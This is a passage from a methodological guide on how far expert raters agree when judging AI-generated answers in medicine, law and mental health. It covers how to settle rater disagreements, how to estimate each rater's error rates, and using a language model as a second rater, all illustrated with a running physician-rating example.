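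Bologna and colleagues had each of their six physicians rate six answers a second time at the end of the study. When judging whole answers, the physicians matched their own earlier verdicts 97% of the time on correctness and 86% on relevance, but only 47% on whether the answer communicated risks. These figures are rough because there were only 36 pairs of ratings per criterion. Still, the physicians' inconsistency with their own ratings may explain why they agreed poorly with each other on risks, since someone who can't reproduce their own verdict is unlikely to match a colleague's.

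### Borderline answers and missing information

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed more about very good and very bad responses than about those in between, but this pattern explained only about 3% of the variation in splits. To get that figure, they measured a response's quality by the share of verdicts in its favour, leaving out the case in question. When they included that case, physicians split on 38.5% of cases where the share was below half and on 1.9% where it was above 94%. Much of that difference is arithmetic, because when two physicians split on a case, half its verdicts are favourable by definition, so it looks borderline whatever the response was like.

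Their result on missing information is more useful. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately labelled what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Perhaps physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good response should make that clear. If a patient doesn't mention their age or other medicines, each physician has to guess, and their guesses may differ.

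These labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in splits. Physicians also didn't judge the same question with and without the missing details, so the conversations may differ in other ways. Still, the developer in the running example could easily add such details to the 300 questions, unless the study is meant to test how the models perform without them.

Borgohain and Mariathas could not reliably predict which cases would split. Given one split case and one unanimous case, a model based on features such as length and wording picked out the split case 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model based on numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing. A developer therefore has no reliable way to find the contentious answers in advance and save second ratings for them.

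### Experts on research reports and scientific answers

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues asked 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, to compare long reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and each had to choose the better report overall. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.43, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.44.

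The reports appeared in random order and the experts could not declare a tie, so the agreement expected by chance is 50% for every topic. Prevalence therefore can't distort the comparison between topics.

| Topic | Fleiss' kappa | Implied percent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.50 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.37 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.35 | 67% |

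Experts agreed more on topics where they could check the claims, but the gap between law and the arts is only eight percentage points. Overall agreement also depends on how the researchers chose and checked the pairs. They discarded reports with evident errors and kept the two best for each question, which made the choices harder. They also reviewed batches with a kappa below 0.4 and sent some pairs to new experts, which may have raised final agreement.

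Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied long answers to scientific questions, mostly in computer science. For each question, two of five experts ranked answers from three systems at a time. The two experts agreed in 55.0% of the pairwise comparisons. This is much lower than 71.4%, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because these experts could declare ties, and a tie from one expert and a winner from the other counted as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues also report 82.9% agreement when such cases get half credit. That figure doesn't fit their description, because half credit for all the remaining 45% would raise the total to only 77.5%.

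The experts also had different priorities. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's overall rankings with their ratings on separate criteria. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended heavily on whether the citations supported the claims. Two such experts could give a pair of answers the same ratings on every criterion and still disagree about which answer was better.

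Differences of opinion remained even when experts knew the subject more deeply. The researchers showed experts passages whose relevance they and a language model had judged differently. Experts who had chosen questions near their field often switched to the model's view, while those who had written questions about their own research more often called the difference subjective.

### Law and mental health

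In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners marked the same 15 essays from a mock exam taken by law students and language models. The examiners had written the questions and the model answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 overall, but it was 0.75 for the ten essays on two of the questions and −0.34 for the five on the third.

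The official marking rules base an essay's grade on whether its conclusion is right and how good its reasoning is. They don't cover essays that reach the right conclusion but omit the decisive section of the law, as three of the five essays did. One examiner treated the reasoning in these essays as nearly worthless and gave marks of 1 or 2 out of 10, while the other two gave 6 to 8. An alpha based on five essays is very imprecise, but the cause of the disagreement is unusually clear, and one more sentence in the rules would probably have removed most of it.

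Two studies of mental health produced nearly opposite results. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models on eight aspects of safety and quality. Although they shared a calibrated rubric, the intraclass correlation ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where errors matter most, and least about those on attention deficit disorder.

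Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. On one aspect, alpha was −0.20. Alpha can fall below zero when one rater is always much stricter than another and the items differ little. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches: putting safety first, keeping the person engaged, or paying attention to cultural background.

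Jafari and colleagues conclude that adding raters can't resolve this kind of disagreement. More raters indeed can't settle which approach is right, but they would make the average score depend less on who happened to be hired. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each approach is.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found much better agreement on a similar subject. Six clinicians, in rotating groups of three, rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians agreed on 74.7% of the ratings. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and the most serious fault they ticked determined the rating.

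The specific form may explain the better result, but Bentley and colleagues also had clinicians rate whole conversations using a few categories, rather than single responses on five-point scales. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so they may have shared habits as well as a rubric.

### Which of these figures can be compared?

The choice of statistic can make one group of experts appear to agree far more closely than another. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated the legal issues that a language model extracted from court judgments. AC2 was at least 0.93 on every criterion, but exact agreement was only 64% on one. Nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale, which keeps AC2 high and makes kappa unstable.

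| Study | Type of judgement | Reported agreement | Main obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Criterion met or not | No split in 77.5% of cases | Most verdicts are positive |
| Lv and colleagues | Better of two reports | 71.4%; Fleiss' kappa 0.43 | Only good reports, no ties |
| Hwang and colleagues | Better of two answers, or a tie | 55.0% | Three possible results |
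| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Marks from 0 to 10 | Alpha 0.36 | Only 15 essays |
| *From Judgments to Issues* | Five-point scale | AC2 0.93 or higher | Ratings hardly vary |
| Jafari and colleagues | Five-point scale | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 | Single responses, eight aspects |
| Bentley and colleagues | Four categories | Alpha 0.77 | Whole conversations, detailed form |

These numbers don't show that lawyers agree less than therapists, or that any other group agrees less than physicians. Comparisons within a study, such as between topics in the research reports or questions in the Thai exam, are safer because the raters and the statistic stay the same. Even then, a coefficient can change with how much the items vary.

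### Experts agree more when the outputs differ more

In *CDTD-Agent*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 30 senior clinicians rate six diabetes care plans for the same patient, four written by AI systems and two by physicians. Agreement, measured by the single-rater intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.045 for the diagnosis to 0.771 for the Western medicine treatment (the plans also covered traditional Chinese medicine).

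| | Diagnosis | Western treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores of the six plans, out of 5 | 3.70 to 4.33 | 1.37 to 4.07 |
| Typical standard deviation of the clinicians' scores for one plan | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| ICC for one clinician | 0.045 | 0.771 |
| ICC for the average of 30 | 0.585 | 0.990 |

The correlation was lower for diagnosis than for treatment mostly because the plans' diagnoses varied less in quality. All six plans had decent diagnoses, while three had treatments that the clinicians considered very poor. The clinicians' scores for a given plan were only slightly more spread out on diagnosis than on treatment. With the same spread of opinion, the correlation for diagnosis would have been about 0.7 if the plans had differed as much in diagnosis as they did in treatment. The low correlation is therefore no evidence that senior clinicians can't judge a diagnosis. The study covered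 only one patient and six plans, so it provides little evidence about other cases.

Hwang and colleagues found the same effect when they recalculated agreement for different sets of systems.

| Systems compared | Experts gave the same result |
|---|---|
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |
| One good, one middling, one poor | 64.1% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| The two best | 55.3% |
| All six | 55.0% |

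The experts and the instructions were the same throughout, but agreement varied by 18 percentage points. Adding an obviously weak model C to the running example would therefore raise agreement without making the comparison between models A and B more reliable.

### Whole answers or single sentences?

Researchers can change the task as well as the items. Bologna and colleagues had their physicians rate whole answers in one part of the study and up to six sentences from each answer in another. They calculated agreement on the individual sentence ratings and on a yes-or-no verdict for each answer derived from those ratings. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and as relevant if any sentence was relevant.

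| Criterion | Whole answer | Separate sentences | Verdict derived from sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues recommend rating sentences for correctness and whole answers for relevance. The advice on relevance makes sense because a sentence can be on topic without helping to answer the question, and raters need the full answer to see what is missing. One physician said highlighted sentences were tricky because they still had to be read in context.

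Most of the rise in agreement on correctness, from 0.74 to 0.90, could come from physicians finding fewer faults, and it doesn't show that they found the same ones. The coefficient is Randolph's kappa, which, like the coefficient S, assumes that every category is equally likely by chance, so it rises when nearly all the ratings are the same. The average correctness score was about 0.97 when physicians rated sentences and 0.88 when they rated whole answers. If two physicians each marked a random 97% of sentences correct and the rest incorrect, kappa would be about 0.91. With 88%, it would be about 0.68.

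The number of categories also affects these figures. On risks, the two sentence-based figures are 0.43 with three categories and 0.27 with two, even though percent agreement is nearly the same (62% and 64%).

Rating individual sentences took nearly twice as long as rating whole answers, but Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences per answer gave results that correlated above 0.8 with those from rating all six. Rating three would take about as long as rating a whole answer. Some of the correlation is automatic, because the three sentences are among the six. It would be about 0.7 even if the sentences in an answer were unrelated in quality.

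The choice of unit also changed which source scored best for correctness, so a developer who compares models with human experts should choose the unit before seeing any results.

*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports a similar gain in law. Legal experts' agreement on correctness improved by 11% when they checked an answer point by point instead of scoring the whole answer from 1 to 5. The rating scale also changed, so the gain could come from either the new scale or the point-by-point checking.

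### Specific criteria, training and comparisons

Gaps in the rules can lead experts to disagree, as the Thai exam shows, but detailed criteria can work well in law. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers reached excellent agreement when a rubric listed the individual issues that a piece of legal reasoning had to cover.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that raters disagreed more often on HealthBench criteria with normative wording, which asks for a value judgement instead of a fact or a procedure, but wording explained only about 1% of the variation. The three language models that classified the criteria agreed only moderately about which ones were normative, which may have hidden part of the effect. All 34 criteria also came from a consensus among physicians, so the comparison may not include any very vague ones.

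Specific criteria can make ratings more reliable by narrowing the question. Raters will agree more on whether a chatbot gave the number of a crisis line than on whether it was supportive. If the developer cares about support, a checklist of such specific items measures only part of it.

There is even less evidence on training, because none of these studies compared trained experts with untrained ones. Lv and colleagues admitted only experts who matched at least 80% of the reference answers on 20 practice pairs, and those experts still disagreed on more than a quarter of the real pairs. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study used a calibrated rubric but agreed poorly. The Thai examiners had no practice round together but agreed well on two of three questions, probably because they had long experience with the same rules.

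Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately skipped a practice round because it would have erased the differences they wanted to study. If the examiners had discussed the omitted section of the law beforehand, the two who favoured high marks might have persuaded the third, and alpha would have risen without anyone establishing that the high marks were right. A developer who trains raters can reduce this risk by recording which rules they settled during training, and why.

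Many researchers prefer comparisons to scores because experts can compare outputs without agreeing on what a "4" means. But the experts who compared research reports and scientific answers still disagreed often. Hwang and colleagues also had experts rate each report on separate criteria, but only one expert rated the reports for each question, so we can't tell from those ratings whether experts agree more on scores or on comparisons. The translation study by Zouhar and colleagues is still the more direct evidence. Annotators' scores differed slightly less when they saw translations side by side.

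### Would another panel reach the same verdict?

Even when the experts on a panel agree with each other, a different panel may reach different conclusions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same 166 papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025), in *ReproHum #0033-05*, repeated a 2022 evaluation of language models as part of ReproNLP, a project in which research teams redo each other's human evaluations. In the original study, three systems each wrote 100 definitions of scientific terms. Two raters marked whether each definition contained a factual error and, if so, how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 4. Florescu and colleagues gave the same 300 definitions and instructions to two doctoral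 students in psychology.

| | Original | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement on whether there is an error | 80% | 76% |
| Alpha on whether there is an error | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Alpha on how serious the error is | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Both raters found an error: SVM reranker | 16% | 57% |
| Both raters found an error: GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| Both raters found an error: DExperts | 67% | 54% |

Raters within each panel agreed almost equally well on whether a definition contained an error, but the two panels reached very different conclusions about which systems were more accurate. In the original study, the SVM reranker was clearly the most accurate and DExperts clearly the least. In the repetition, the three systems were within six percentage points of each other, and the SVM reranker came last. With 100 definitions per system, a six-point gap could easily be chance, so the repetition gives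 no real reason to prefer any of them.

The definitions hadn't changed, so the new results must come from the raters or the way they worked. Stricter rating alone can't explain them, because a stricter panel would have found more errors in all three systems, and the new raters found fewer in DExperts' outputs. The alpha of 0.59 measured how closely the first two raters agreed with each other, but it couldn't show whether other raters would agree with them. A developer who relied on it would have chosen a system that the next two raters ranked last.

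Florescu and colleagues also tested whether specialists agree more closely. Two medical students rated the 174 medical definitions and reached an alpha of 0.68 on whether there was an error. A student and a more senior physicist rated the 42 physics definitions and reached 0.79. The researchers conclude that expertise makes it easier to agree on factual mistakes, but helps less with agreeing on how serious they are. Alpha for seriousness was 0.51 in medicine and 0.37 in physics.

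This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The paper gives the psychology students' agreement only for all 300 definitions, and the medical and physics terms may have been easier to judge. The physics result is also sensitive to a single rating. The two raters agreed that 39 of the 42 definitions contained errors and that two were acceptable, and they disagreed on one. If one rater had rejected one of the two accepted definitions, alpha would have dropped from 0.79 to 0.48.

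The 2022 study's results on fluency held up better in two earlier repetitions described by Florescu and colleagues. One team found lower agreement than in the original but broadly the same differences between the systems, and the other ranked the systems in the same order. Raters can judge fluency without knowing the subject, but to check facts they have to know them or look them up, and decide whether an incomplete definition counts as wrong. The psychology students reported trouble with incomplete definitions and asked for clearer examples of each level of inaccuracy.

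## What should be done when two raters disagree?

On 18 of the 120 double-rated answers in the running example, one physician accepted the answer and the other rejected it. Before publishing a score, the developer has to decide how to count each disagreement. The developer can turn the two conflicting ratings into one final rating, which is called adjudication, or leave the conflict unresolved. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how papers report annotation, distinguishes several methods, and the table covers the main ones. The table's times assume four minutes per reading and ten minutes per discussion.

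| Option | Main assumption | Extra expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both ratings and publish the split | Both verdicts are worth knowing | None |
| Average the two | Each verdict deserves equal weight | None |
| Ask a third rater | Two matching verdicts are more trustworthy than one | 1.2 hours |
| Discuss to consensus | Raters recognise their mistakes when they hear the other's reasons | 6 hours |
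| Let a senior expert decide | The senior expert is right more often | 1.2 hours of a scarcer person |
| Model each rater's errors | Raters make their mistakes independently | 8 hours, if all 120 answers get a third rating |

### What the splits do to the score

Both physicians accepted 90 answers and both rejected 12, so the score depends on the other 18.

| A split counts as | Acceptable answers | Acceptance rate |
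|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 108 | 90% |
| Half | 99 | 82.5% |
| Unacceptable | 90 | 75% |

If a split counts as half, an answer's score is the chance that one of its two physicians, picked at random, accepts it. This score is comparable with the single ratings in the rest of the study. The strict rule rejects an answer if either physician rejects it. That suits a developer screening for dangerous answers, but it makes double-rated answers look worse than single-rated ones because they have two chances to be rejected.

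The rule for resolving disagreements can also change which model scores higher. Suppose the physicians disagreed on 12 of model A's 60 double-rated answers and on 6 of model B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept / split / both reject | 44 / 12 / 4 | 46 / 6 / 8 |
| Splits count as acceptable | 93% | 87% |
| Splits count as half | 83% | 82% |
| Splits count as unacceptable | 73% | 77% |

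Ariel and Laban compare three rules for combining two raters' scores in their October 2026 benchmark of chatbots that comfort people when they should be helping them. Both raters scored each response from 0 to 3. The benchmark counted a response as a failure if the average was at least 2, and 7.8% of responses failed. The failure rate would be 7.2% if both raters had to give at least 2, and 15.5% if one was enough.

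Averaging the two scores is almost as strict here as requiring both raters to fail a response, although the paper describes it as a neutral middle option. A response with scores of 1 and 2 averages 1.5 and passes. Giving each rater's verdict half the weight would have produced a failure rate of about 11.4%. The rankings of the 18 models were very similar under all three rules, with correlations above 0.9, but some pairs of models switched order. Nemotron failed less often than GPT-4o under the averaging rule (8.7% against 11.8%) but more often when a fail from one rater was enough (24.8% against 18.4%).

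### Asking a third rater

A third physician can read the 18 split answers without seeing the earlier verdicts, and the majority decides. If one of the first two physicians made a mistake, the third will probably correct it. If half of all physicians would accept each answer, the third would accept about nine of the 18. The overall rate would stay near 82.5%, but a different third physician would reverse about half of the individual labels. A tie-breaking vote is therefore safer for estimating an average than for deciding which answers to remove from a leaflet.

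With more than two categories, three raters can each choose a different label. In *SafeTutors*, this happened on 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%), and a senior researcher decided them. Larger panels can also fail to reach a majority, as eight pathologists did on 9.1% of 792 skin lesions in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*. The most experienced of the eight then chose the label, despite having already voted.

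The third rater needs the same information as the first two. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two specialists disagreed on how to classify 12 cases of gum disease. They settled five by discussion and sent seven to a third specialist, who saw only written summaries for data-protection reasons. The first two had used full charts and radiographs.

In *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of OpenBioLLM in neurology* (Habibi, Rajai Firouzabadi and colleagues, 2025), two doctors independently rated a model's diagnoses in 25 neurology cases, then discussed their differences with a third assessor to reach one final rating per case. Kappa between the two doctors, reported separately, was 0.93 for accuracy, which implies about one disagreement in the 25 cases. The third assessor could therefore have changed the model's accuracy score of 38% by only two percentage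 points, or four if the doctors had chosen opposite ends of the scale.

### Discussing to consensus

Discussion takes longer than a vote, but it can reveal why the raters disagreed. Ariel and Laban's procedure calls for it when two scores differ by at least two points. Both raters reread the notes on what a good response needs, exchange scores and written reasons, and agree on a final score, which may differ from both originals. Scores one point apart stand without discussion. This saves time, but it skips disagreements between 1 and 2, where only one of the scores marks the response as failed. A developer could instead have raters discuss every disagreement that might change the reported result.

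Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used a similar threshold in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, though their raters judged how demanding test questions were, not how good a model's answers were. Five of the researchers shared 900 questions, and three of them independently rated each question from 0 to 5. In what they call a Delphi consensus meeting, they then discussed every question whose highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart until they agreed. For the rest, they used the majority rating. This rule never produces a tie with three raters, because three whole-number ratings within one point of each other always include two that match, but it would produce one if there were only two raters and they differed by a point.

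The researchers traced their disagreements to misread terms, gaps in knowledge and cultural differences. They also found a few ratings that the raters could no longer explain. A vote would have resolved the disagreements without revealing any of this.

The main danger in a discussion is that a senior or confident person wins the argument without being right. The original Delphi method reduces this risk by having experts answer anonymously over several rounds, a protection that an open meeting lacks. The developer can restore some of it by asking both physicians to write down their reasons before they talk and to rate the answer again in private afterwards. Recording whose verdict prevailed also helps. If the more senior physician won 15 of the 18 discussions, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but that physician might have been right more often. Checking some of those answers against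 guidelines would help to show whether seniority or accuracy decided the outcome.

### Letting a senior expert decide

In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, a senior haematologist saw two annotators' conflicting answers side by side, with the evidence each had selected, and could choose either or give a third. The researchers sorted the disputes into five kinds, one of which was answers that differed only in wording. Seeing both answers makes the expert's decision quicker and better informed, but lets a persuasive annotator influence it.

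A senior expert's verdict is still one person's rating. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) divided chatbot responses to medical questions into short sections and hired medical experts and fact-checkers to decide whether disputed sections contained errors. Some sections went to two medical experts or two fact-checkers. The medical experts agreed with each other on 81% of 114 sections, and the fact-checkers on 67% of 203. Krippendorff's alpha for the medical experts was only 0.05, partly because they found errors in nearly every section they reviewed.

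Cecil and Freedman's study also shows a weakness of reviewing only disputes. The first annotators were unanimous on 1,339 of 1,741 sections, and they agreed that there was an error in only six of those. Besides the disputed sections, medical experts reviewed sections in which a language model had flagged an error that no annotator had marked. They found errors in about 84% of all 834 sections, so many of the unanimous verdicts were probably wrong. The contrast may be exaggerated, because the experts read comments alleging errors before giving their final verdict. Some of the comments also concerned faulty citations or missing information, which the first annotators' labels did not cover.

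The developer in the running example could mix some of the 102 agreed answers in with the 18 disputed ones that go to the senior physician. Otherwise nobody would discover an outdated dose that both physicians had accepted.

Reviewing only the disagreements that could help one side can bias the result. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) checked an automatic classifier against human labels for 98 items. At first, the researchers reviewed only the human labels that conflicted with the classifier, so the review could change the result only in the classifier's favour. One of the classifier's scores was 0.950 with this review, and 0.975 against a second annotator's labels alone. A third person, who saw nobody else's labels, then settled every item on which the classifier and the two annotators were not unanimous, and the score fell to 0.900.

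### Estimating each rater's errors

A majority vote gives a careless physician as much influence as a careful one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a model that estimates each rater's error rates even when nobody knows the correct verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts, the model estimates how often each physician accepts good answers and how often they accept bad ones. The calculation alternates between estimating the correct verdicts and estimating the raters' error rates.

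1. Start with a rough probability that each answer is good, such as the share of its raters who accepted it.
2. Use these probabilities as weights to estimate every physician's two rates and the overall share of good answers.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer is good.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the third step, the weight for "good" is the overall share of good answers multiplied by the probability of each physician's verdict if the answer is good. The weight for "bad" is calculated the same way. Suppose 85% of answers are good. Also suppose a careful physician accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, while a careless physician accepts 85% of good answers and 50% of bad ones.

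| | Weight for "good" | Weight for "bad" | Probability that the answer is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful accepts, careless rejects | 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.121 | 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0075 | 94% |
| Careless accepts, careful rejects | 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.036 | 0.15 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.0675 | 35% |

Averaging would count both of these splits as half. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the model does better than a majority vote when raters have different error patterns.

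It needs more data than the running example provides. Even if all six physicians had the same error rates, at least two very different explanations would fit the 90 joint acceptances, 18 splits and 12 joint rejections.

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are truly good | 90% | 75% |
| Good answers that a physician accepts | 91% | 98% |
| Bad answers that a physician accepts | 3% | 37% |
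| Split answers that are truly good | 17 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Split answers that a third physician would accept | 16 of 18 | 9 of 18 |

In the first explanation, the physicians are too strict and nearly all the splits are good answers. In the second, they are too lenient and most of the splits are bad answers. Two ratings per answer cannot distinguish these cases, but the last row shows how a third could. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reports more generally that the joint ratings of three raters can be enough to determine the model, while those of pairs are enough only under extra conditions.

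*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) states the model's key assumption that raters' verdicts are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed. Physicians who learned the same outdated dose violate this assumption. Their agreement would raise the model's estimate of their accuracy and lower its estimate for a colleague who knows the new guideline. The model also assumes that each physician has the same error rates on easy and hard questions, although an extension called GLAD adds a difficulty parameter for each item.

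### Calculate agreement before settling disputes

Once the physicians have settled the 18 disagreements, every answer has one label, and agreement calculated from those labels is 100% whatever the physicians first thought. Comparing each physician with the final labels also inflates agreement, though less obviously. Suppose a third physician sides with the first rater on nine of the disagreements and with the second on the other nine. Each rater then matches the final label on 111 of the 120 answers, and kappa rises from 0.48 to about 0.74. The raters are no more consistent than before. Kappa rises because each is compared with labels they helped to create.

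Zhou and colleagues avoided this by measuring agreement between their raters before the meeting. Ariel and Laban's guidelines also forbid raters to discuss scores until they have finished scoring independently.

### When only the overlap sample has final labels

Adjudicating the overlap sample holds its 120 answers to a different standard from the 480 that were rated once. Suppose the first physicians accepted 100 of the 120 and 400 of the 480, or 83.3% in both cases. A senior physician then reviews the 18 answers on which the two raters disagreed and accepts six, which leaves 96 acceptable answers in the overlap sample, or 80%. The lower rate doesn't mean that the overlap questions were harder. Combining the two parts gives 496 of 600, or 82.7%, which mixes the verdicts of single physicians with those of a stricter procedure.

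The developer can keep to a single physician's standard by counting each split as half. The total is then 99 + 400 = 499 of 600, or 83.2%, and the developer reports the adjudicated 80% separately as a result for the overlap sample.

Alternatively, the developer can estimate how adjudication would have changed the other 480 answers. Statisticians call this double sampling. Suppose the senior physician accepted four of the ten disputed answers that the first physician had accepted, and two of the eight that the first had rejected.

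1. Of the 100 answers that the first physician accepted, 90 + 4 = 94 have a final label of acceptable, or 94%.
2. Of the 20 that the first physician rejected, two do, or 10%.
3. Among the 480 single-rated answers, this predicts 400 × 0.94 + 80 × 0.10 = 384 acceptable ones.
4. The estimate for the whole study is (96 + 384) / 600 = 80%.

If the first physicians had accepted only 360 of the 480, the same steps would give 74%. The method works only if the developer chose the overlap sample at random, and it adds about two percentage points of uncertainty because the two rates come from 120 answers. To compare models A and B, the developer should estimate the rates separately for each model, in case adjudication is stricter for one of them. Using final labels for one model and single ratings for the other would bring back the unfairness that careful assignment prevents.

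### Is disagreement an error?

Third raters, senior experts and the Dawid–Skene model are all used to find a single correct label. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that this search often makes subjective choices look like facts. A majority vote erases the views of minority groups, and high agreement can come from removing raters who dissent. The paper favours publishing the distribution of labels. Its argument is strongest for judgements such as whether a remark is offensive, where a rater's background is part of what the researcher wants to know. A distribution would be less helpful for a question about a drug dose, because it could make a mistake look like a valid opinion.

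Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, offer a way to choose between the two views for programs that sort items into categories. They ask whether each item has an objective answer and whether an obvious mistake does the same harm as a subtle one. If the answer to either question is no, they recommend scoring the program against one rater at a time and averaging the scores, rather than scoring it against the majority vote. If both answers are yes, researchers should find the true answers, for example by waiting for a biopsy to show whether a tumour was present.

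Resnick and colleagues conclude that no method is theoretically justified when both conditions hold but the truth is unavailable. They prove that a single rater can rank two programs correctly while a panel of three reverses the order. They consider this combination of circumstances uncommon. It may arise with some medical questions, but an evaluator can often look up the facts.

Some researchers combine the two views. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a senior expert settles disputed items and the researchers use the pattern of disputes to improve their instructions, but they accept that some disagreement is "reasonable pluralism". They still take a majority vote if the experts cannot agree, so the final label does not show that disagreement. *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a collection of annotated arguments, includes every original label as well as the final ones. The final labels alone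 would not show that its annotators were unanimous on less than a third of the labels for parts of an argument.

| Criterion | What a split probably means | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The dose matches the current guideline | Somebody made a mistake | Look it up and correct the label |
| The answer tells the patient when to seek emergency care | Somebody missed a sentence, or the rubric is vague | Reread the answer and clarify the rubric |
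| The answer is empathetic | The raters have different tastes | Publish the spread |
| The advice is cautious enough where the evidence is unsettled | The raters tolerate different risks | Publish the spread, with each side's reasons |

The verdict "acceptable" in the running example mixes all of these. The developer could ask the physicians to record why they rejected each answer. Suppose 11 of the 18 splits concern facts and seven concern tone. If a check of the guidelines shows that four of the 11 answers were correct, and each dispute about tone counts as half an acceptable answer, the overlap sample has 90 + 4 + 3.5 = 97.5 acceptable answers, or 81%. The developer can publish this figure beside the original result, in which both physicians accepted 75% of the answers, both rejected 10% and they split on 15%.

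## Can a language model be the second rater?

In the running example, 480 of the 600 answers have only one rating, and a second physician would need 32 hours to read them. Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, had GPT-4 rate answers in 1.7 seconds and for less than a cent each. At that rate, GPT-4 would rate the 480 answers in about 13 minutes for $4.

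The developer could use a language model as a rater, often called an automatic grader, in three ways that each need different evidence. The model could replace the second physician, flag answers that a second physician should read, or rate every answer while physicians check a sample.

| Use of the grader | Figures the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Replace the second physician | Agreement between the grader and single physicians, next to agreement between physicians on the same answers |
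| Flag answers for a second physician | The share of bad answers that the grader flags, and the share of its flags that are correct |
| Rate everything | How often physicians accept the answers that the grader accepts, and those that it rejects, separately for models A and B |

Percent agreement is a poor measure of how well a grader flags answers for a second reading. In the overlap sample, the first physicians accepted 100 answers and the second physicians rejected ten of those. Suppose a grader flags 15 of the 100, including six of the ten. It matches the second physicians on 87 answers. A grader that flagged nothing would match them on 90 but find none of the ten. If the first physicians also accepted 400 of the single-rated answers, the grader that found six of the ten would reduce the number needing a second reading from 400 to about 60, and those 60 would include about 24 of the 40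 that a second physician would reject. But the detection rate of six out of ten is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 83%.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), the researchers and a grader judged whether 105 responses from recent models gave a faithful description. They agreed on 102, but the grader called every response faithful, including the three that the researchers considered inaccurate, so kappa is 0.

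### Comparing the grader with one expert at a time

To test whether a grader can replace an expert, researchers usually take items that at least two experts have rated and compare expert–grader agreement with expert–expert agreement. The comparison is fair if the grader is compared with one expert at a time, as each expert is. In the running example, the developer would measure the grader's agreement with the first physician on the 120 answers, then with the second, and average the two results.

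Many researchers instead score the grader against the average of a panel. Averaging removes noise, so almost any competent rater will correlate better with the average than with one of its members. If two experts' ratings correlate at r, a further expert's correlation with the average of k others is

r × √( k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) ).

With the running example's 0.48, this gives the following figures.

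| Physicians in the average | Correlation with one further physician |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
| No limit | 0.69 |

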